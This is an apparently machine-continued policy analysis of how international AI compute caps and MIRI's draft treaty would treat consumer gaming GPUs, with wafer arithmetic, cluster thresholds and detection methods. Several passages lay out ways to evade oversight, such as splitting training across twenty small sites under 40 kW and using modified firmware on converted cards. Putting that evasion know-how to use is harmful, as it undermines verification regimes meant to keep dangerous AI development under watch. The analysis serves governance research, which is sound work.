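The RTX 4090's peer-to-peer block was only in the driver. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Tiny Corp, an American company that builds AI computers, released its own driver in June 2024 that allowed direct transfers between cards. Anyone with an RTX 4090 could then use that driver. A lock in firmware would probably not last much longer than the driver block did, because workshops that convert cards already use modified firmware.

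The half-speed limit is the more encouraging example. Removing it would double a gaming card's BF16 training speed, so laboratories have a strong incentive to try. A few may have removed it secretly, but the limit has clearly survived much better than the other two. NVIDIA probably sets it permanently in the chip. It also applies to every calculation of a certain type, while the mining limiter relied on detecting what a program was doing, so miners could try to disguise their work.

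This favours a simple, permanent limit on outgoing data over a lock meant to detect AI training. The limit would need no secret keys and would stay with the die when a workshop moved the die to a new board. A tamper-resistant case around the card would help much less, since workshops replace everything except the die and the memory. It would also stop owners from cleaning or repairing their cards.

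Nobody can tighten a permanent limit when training methods improve. CNAS's updateable limits would solve this, but a mistaken or stolen update could unlock many cards at once. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand, and would need considerable strengthening. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, similarly says that some mechanisms could take years to develop securely, and recommends giving companies time to comply.

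Millions of cards are already in use without such a limit, and governments could hardly recall them. The RTX 4090, its 48 GB version, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 would all fail a test that required one, and buyers of the PRO 6000 often want to use several together. A cap that started today would have to exempt existing gaming cards on some other ground and require the lock only on new models. The old cards would matter less as accelerators improved. An H100 has six times the BF16 training speed of an RTX 4090, and a B200 already has nearly fourteen times that of the 4090.

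## What caps on wafers, chips or clusters would do about gaming cards

A cap could count wafers leaving the factory, chips sold, or cards gathered into a cluster, and gaming cards cause a different problem in each case. The problem with counting wafers is that NVIDIA can turn a wafer of RTX 5090 dies into professional cards with 2.4 times the training speed. A chip cap that covers only accelerators pushes buyers towards gaming cards. A cap on clusters disturbs gamers least, but inspectors have to find the clusters. They would probably find 10,000 gaming cards in one place but could easily miss 500.

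### What one wafer can become

Factories make dies on wafers, which are round slices of silicon 300 mm across. A standard estimate of how many whole dies fit on a wafer divides the wafer's area by the die's area S, then subtracts the dies lost at the edge. For a wafer of diameter d:

dies ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The RTX 5090's die, GB202, has an area of 750 mm², so a wafer holds about 94 − 24 = 70 of them.

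The next table uses die areas from NVIDIA's architecture papers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all of these chips with the same process, called 4N. The last column uses BF16 speed with FP32 accumulation and assumes that every die works.

| Product | Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | H100-equivalents per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 609 | 89 | 15 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | 609 | 89 | 33 |
| RTX 5080 | 378 | 153 | 17 |
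| RTX 5090 | 750 | 70 | 15 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 750 | 70 | 36 |
| H100 | 814 | 63 | 63 |

A wafer of gaming dies provides about a quarter as much training speed as a wafer of H100s, and the size of the gaming die hardly changes this. The RTX 5080 has a smaller die than the RTX 5090 but provides slightly more computing power per wafer, and a cap that counted only large dies would leave it out.

An inspector at the factory could easily tell a GB202 wafer from an H100 wafer, but could not tell which products the GB202 dies will go into. Tom's Hardware lists four such products: the RTX 5090 and the professional RTX PRO 5000, 5500 and 6000. NVIDIA decides between them after the wafer is finished, when it tests the dies, configures them and puts them on boards.

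If a cap exempted about 14,300 wafers, enough for a million RTX 5090s, the dies would provide 212,000 H100-equivalents as gaming cards or 509,000 as RTX PRO 6000s. Defects would lower the RTX PRO 6000 figure more, because that card needs 188 of the die's 192 processing units to work, while an RTX 5090 needs only 170. But NVIDIA could use many of the weaker dies in the RTX PRO 5500, which also needs 170. If that card accumulates at full speed, a wafer of them provides about 30 H100-equivalents.

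A wafer cap with a gaming exemption would therefore require tracking each die until it became part of a finished card. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes similar tracking for AI chips. Inspectors would monitor the manufacture of the processors and their memory, then testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reached a declared datacentre. Gaming cards go to shops instead, so the tracking would have to stop there.

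The commentary on the draft treaty suggests recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These features don't distinguish the two GB202 cards from each other, because both have such circuits (tensor cores) and neither has HBM.

Inspectors might prefer to count HBM, because only three companies make it, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Counting HBM would exempt every gaming card without anyone having to define "gaming card". It would also exempt the RTX PRO 6000, which has half an H100's training speed.

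### If the cap counts only accelerators

A cap on accelerator sales would make accelerators scarce and leave gaming cards as the obvious substitute. Something like this has already happened in China, where one factory's monthly output of converted gaming cards roughly quadrupled after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The later rise in the RTX 5090's price is weaker evidence of this substitution, since expensive memory and falling supply could explain much of it.

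Buyers would probably substitute gaming cards for AI accelerators more under a worldwide cap than they have under US export controls. IAPS expected Chinese demand for gaming cards to depend on the supply of Chinese chips, on smuggling, and on access to foreign cloud services. Chinese buyers have used all three. A worldwide cap that worked would restrict accelerators from every source, so gaming cards would be one of the few alternatives left.

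Accelerator prices would not have to rise very far for this to happen. Including five years of electricity, BF16 arithmetic costs the same on an $8,500 RTX 5090 as on an H100 priced at about $49,000. If accelerator prices doubled, as server prices did on China's black market in 2026, a $30,000 H100 would cost $60,000.

NVIDIA would also have a reason to make more gaming cards. If a cap stopped it from selling H100s, it could order GB202 dies from the same TSMC production lines. Each wafer would provide 15 H100-equivalents instead of 63, so a complete switch would recover about 24 per cent of the training speed the cap removed. If the cap also exempted the RTX PRO 6000, the switch could recover 57 per cent.

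Memory supply would limit how fast NVIDIA could do this. A wafer's worth of RTX 5090s needs 1,120 memory chips, and graphics memory was already scarce in 2026. Slow links between the cards would further reduce their value in very large clusters. The cap would still work, since it would remove at least three-quarters of the training speed, but its drafters would have to set it lower to allow for the leak.

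### Giving every die a weight

A cap could instead count each gaming card as a fraction of an H100, but the fraction is hard to choose. An RTX 5090 would count as 0.21 of an H100 based on its own BF16 speed, or 0.51 based on the speed the same die reaches in an RTX PRO 6000.

The lower weight is fair to gamers but relies on NVIDIA's half-speed limit, which nobody is publicly known to have removed. The higher weight would still be right if someone removed the limit or if NVIDIA moved the dies into professional cards. Under a yearly cap of one million H100-equivalents, a million RTX 5090s would use 21 per cent of it at the lower weight and 51 per cent at the higher one.

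Either weight could drive gaming cards off the market. If NVIDIA can sell only a fixed amount of computing power, it will sell the products that earn the most from it. An RTX 5090 would use up as much of the cap as 0.21 of an H100. At $30,000 per H100, that share would bring in about $6,350, more than three times the gaming card's launch price. NVIDIA would have to charge gamers far more or stop serving them. The same incentive exists without a cap. A wafer of GB202 dies yields about $140,000 worth of RTX 5090s at launch prices but about $595,000 worth of RTX PRO 6000s, and NVIDIA has reportedly stopped making the gaming card to save its dies for professional cards.

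A separate allowance for gaming cards would avoid this. Regulators could permit, say, 14,300 gaming wafers a year and forbid NVIDIA to use them for anything else. They would know in advance that the leak could not exceed 509,000 H100-equivalents, the total if every die ended up in a professional card.

Inspectors could check the allowance with a registry like the one proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Chip factories would report their production volumes and sales to an international body, which would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and large computer users' purchases. The number of GB202 dies leaving TSMC should equal the number in finished cards, in stock and in scrap. The paper says the registry's first step is to define a high-performance AI chip, and that definition would have to include gaming dies for the registry to track them.

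### Counting cards once they are together

The draft treaty leaves individual cards alone and counts them once somebody has gathered enough of them. It requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared, monitored facility. A set of AI chips is covered if it has either of the following:

- more computing capacity than 16 H100s
- more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, which is what 16 H100s have

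Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job over any network. The draft's definition of AI chips can include gaming cards, so gaming cards can form a covered cluster.

The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100s partly because individuals rarely own that many. A set cost about $500,000 in 2025. An equivalent set of gaming cards is cheaper, and the number of cards in it depends on how inspectors measure performance. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The two measures agree for an accelerator, but a gaming card has a much higher TPP than its training speed would suggest. The table shows the smallest number of cards that would exceed the limit under each test.

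| | RTX 4090 | 48 GB RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 48 | 48 | 38 | 32 |
| Speed in BF16 training | 96 | 96 | 76 | 32 |
| Memory | 54 | 27 | 41 | 14 |

The TPP test would require monitoring for 38 RTX 5090s, which cost $76,000 at the launch price. The memory test catches converted cards particularly well, since 27 RTX 4090s with 48 GB each exceed the limit.

Luo and colleagues started training Puro-2B on the Tsinghua cluster with 24 RTX 5090s, which together have 768 GB of memory and the TPP of 10 H100s, well within both limits. The 96 cards they used later count as 41 H100s and would have to be in a declared facility. The draft also requires developers to report and get approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, and the whole run took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. If the team had stayed with 24 cards, the run would have taken about 33 days instead of 17.6. No inspector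 would have been watching the cluster, so the authorities would have had to rely on the team to report the run.

The draft bans all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the per-card speed of Puro-2B's first phase, 37 RTX 5090s would take 3.6 years to reach that limit. The authors estimate that 16 H100s would take two years, so gaming cards do not weaken the limit. The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ FLOP, which the same 37 cards could reach in a little over four months.

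### Problems with the cluster rule

The cluster rule counts cards in the same place whether or not anybody connects them, so it covers some harmless collections. It would cover a shop with 38 boxed RTX 5090s in its storeroom, or a games studio with 38 PCs that each contain one. The rule would therefore need an exception for shop stock and ordinary PCs, and inspectors would have to check that the exempted PCs were ordinary.

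Under the draft treaty, governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Measured by TPP, a sale of three RTX 5090s would cross that threshold. The draft rejects registering every chip, partly because few chips were expected to remain outside clusters once governments had catalogued them. That may be true of accelerators, but gamers own very large numbers of gaming cards, and nearly all of those are outside clusters.

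A developer could also divide the cards among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of splitting a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 datacentres with 5,000 each. It suggests that a government breaking an agreement could accept a 30 per cent increase in cost. The same method could work with small groups of gaming cards. If the activations were kept in the host computers' memory, 37 RTX 5090s would have just enough memory to hold a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model. Twenty such groups would have 740 cards. At the speed per card in the second phase of Puro-2B, they could match Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens in about 39 days, plus some time lost to slow connections between the groups.

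That would break the draft treaty, because the groups would be working together. But inspectors would have to find 20 rooms that each drew less than 40 kilowatts.

The limit on memory is meant to make this kind of training harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with advances in distributed training. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty. For gaming cards, the limit would have to include the host computers' memory, because programs such as LLMQ and RoundPipe keep most of a model there.

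### Proposals that leave gaming cards out

The first detailed plan for verifying rules on AI training, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), covers only specialised datacentre chips and deliberately exempts gaming cards, naming the RTX 4090 as an example. Datacentre chips would occasionally save a record of the model in their memory, so that inspectors could later check a random sample of chips for forbidden training runs. Enforcing such rules on personal computers would require surveillance of private citizens, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

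Shavit accepts that chips outside the system set a minimum size for the training runs the system can reliably detect, because anyone could do a smaller run on untracked hardware.

The technical reason for the exemption was the RTX 4090's slow links. Shavit wrote that large-scale training on gaming cards might be possible, but with substantial penalties in cost and speed. The MEPipe and Puro-2B teams later found smaller penalties, at least for clusters of up to about a hundred cards. The argument still holds for clusters of many thousands.

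Shavit also listed three things governments could try if gaming cards became practical for large runs:

- look for undeclared datacentres, as nuclear inspectors look for undeclared facilities
- regulate the fast network switches that connect servers
- modify the cards so that inspectors can monitor them, for example by permanently attaching each one to a particular host processor

Regulating network switches looks the most useful for mid-sized clusters, since both of those teams used much faster networks than a home or ordinary office needs. But many legitimate businesses also buy fast switches, and a single eight-card server does not need one. Modifying the cards would be much harder because their owners would first have to hand them over.

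Other proposals mostly postpone the question of gaming cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the RTX 5090 as a borderline case and deliberately gives no exact figure for "large-scale" computing. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only accelerators and leaves gaming cards to later research.

### How inspectors would notice a room of 500 cards

Electricity use probably wouldn't reveal a room with 500 gaming cards. The cards alone would draw 225 kilowatts if they were RTX 4090s and 288 if they were RTX 5090s. If each group of eight shared a server that drew another 1.5 kilowatts, and cooling added 30 per cent, the room would need between 410 and 500 kilowatts, roughly as much as several hundred American homes.

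That is within the normal range for a business. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 datacentres worldwide that draw more than 100 kilowatts, and notes that millions of mid-sized commercial customers use about that much. An electricity company that looked for loads that stay the same day and night would also find cold stores, telephone exchanges, cryptocurrency mines and some factories.

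Satellites would not help much either. The same paper describes software by Joshua Clymer that looks for datacentres in satellite images. In the test, it found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Two of those drew 0.5 megawatts, about the same as the room of RTX 5090s. Large datacentres are recognisable mainly by their cooling towers, while small ones use the same air conditioning as other buildings.

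Gaming cards are nevertheless easier to detect than accelerators with the same training speed. An RTX 5090 needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, which is also what the paper assumes for an H100. Ten megawatts therefore supports about 10,000 of either. But 10,000 RTX 5090s provide only about 2,100 H100-equivalents, so satellites could detect a hidden gaming cluster at about a fifth of the computing power of an H100 cluster.

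Sales records might reveal a cluster before anyone switched it on. Onni Aarne and James Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of their gaming cards went to ordinary consumers. If one buyer has secretly bought a share s of the cards and inspectors trace n cards chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of that buyer's cards is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table assumes a million cards sold and a trace that always reveals the real buyer.

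| Cards taken by one buyer | Chance of discovery with 300 traces | Traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | About 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 60,000 | Almost 100% | About 50 |

Real traces would be less reliable, because owners resell cards and smugglers can recruit other people to buy them. Still, 6,000 traces a year is possible, and tracing may be the best way to find a room of 500 cards that nobody has reported. It would not find cards from before the checks began.

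### Why the leak may not matter

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement could probably exempt gaming cards, provided governments made some effort to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. They expect intelligence agencies and datacentre inspectors to notice quickly if a government or large company used gaming cards on a large scale. Small groups could still get enough cards to run or adapt a model, but they could do little harm if developers prevented them from getting the most powerful models.

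They also doubt that restricting new cards would help much if small amounts of computing did become dangerous. Governments could not realistically recall the cards already sold, so they would have to rely on police and intelligence work anyway. As a cheaper measure, Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on fast networking or on the ability to run any software. Console makers already sell powerful graphics hardware that is awkward to use for anything but games.

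The argument is strong when a cap is loose, because inspectors will miss some accelerators too. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million AI chips worldwide could be unaccounted for, and that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a small share of the world's computing power could fall within the checks' margin of error. A room of gaming cards equivalent to 106 H100s is insignificant by comparison.

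Some proposed caps are far tighter than others. The next table converts limits on computing speed from three proposals into numbers of RTX 5090s, using BF16 speed and 1 kilowatt per card. The figures for *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and for *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, come from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Rule | Limit | RTX 5090s | Power |
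|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 477,000 | 480 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 47,700 | 48 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licence | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 4,770 | 4.8 MW |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 477 | 0.5 MW |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Monitoring | 16 H100s | 76 (38 by TPP) | 0.08 MW |

Both bans could safely exempt gaming cards, because a cluster large enough to break either ban would be visible from space, and nobody is known to have run one even a hundredth of that size efficiently. The two lowest limits would have to cover gaming cards, because a university department or a small company could buy enough of them to exceed the limit and put them in an ordinary building. A limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is the hardest to judge. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of that size, but a buyer would have trouble getting the nearly 5,000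 cards needed without distributors or informants noticing.

### What happens as training becomes more efficient

A cap that is loose today will have to tighten, because better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this need falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Keep the Future Human* would let an international agency lower its limits to compensate. As the computing needed falls, a smaller number of gaming cards is enough to matter.

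Roughly 6,000 RTX 5090s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, in 100 days. The table shows how many would be enough to train an equally capable model later, if the cards did not improve.

| Years from now | 3 times less computing a year | 10 times less | 60 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 600 | 100 |
| 2 | 670 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

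Governments now have little reason to fear a model as capable as GPT-4. No cluster of gaming cards could realistically do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, but a single card would be enough after about 12 years at the slowest rate of progress, or a little over three years at the fastest. Progress can also come in jumps. The commentary on the draft treaty cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

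Aarne and Petrie answer that the same improvements help developers with large datacentres, who will therefore stay ahead and can use their better models for defence. In their view, an agreement would then need to control only the most advanced models of the day, and gaming cards would always be too slow to train those.

That works for a cap that lets the leading developers continue under supervision, but not for one that stops them, which is what MIRI wants. If nobody may train a stronger model, the best permitted models stay where they are while models trained on gaming cards catch up. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such restriction. How long a strict cap could leave out gaming cards would depend more on the research restrictions than on the cards.

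A cap on training also does little about models that already exist. Barnett puts the largest open models at about 1 TB, which would fit on thirty-two RTX 5090s, a number within both of the draft treaty's limits. If a dangerous model became public, inspectors would have to look for groups of a few dozen cards, and for single cards once somebody had made a version small enough to run on one. The treaty's drafters doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.
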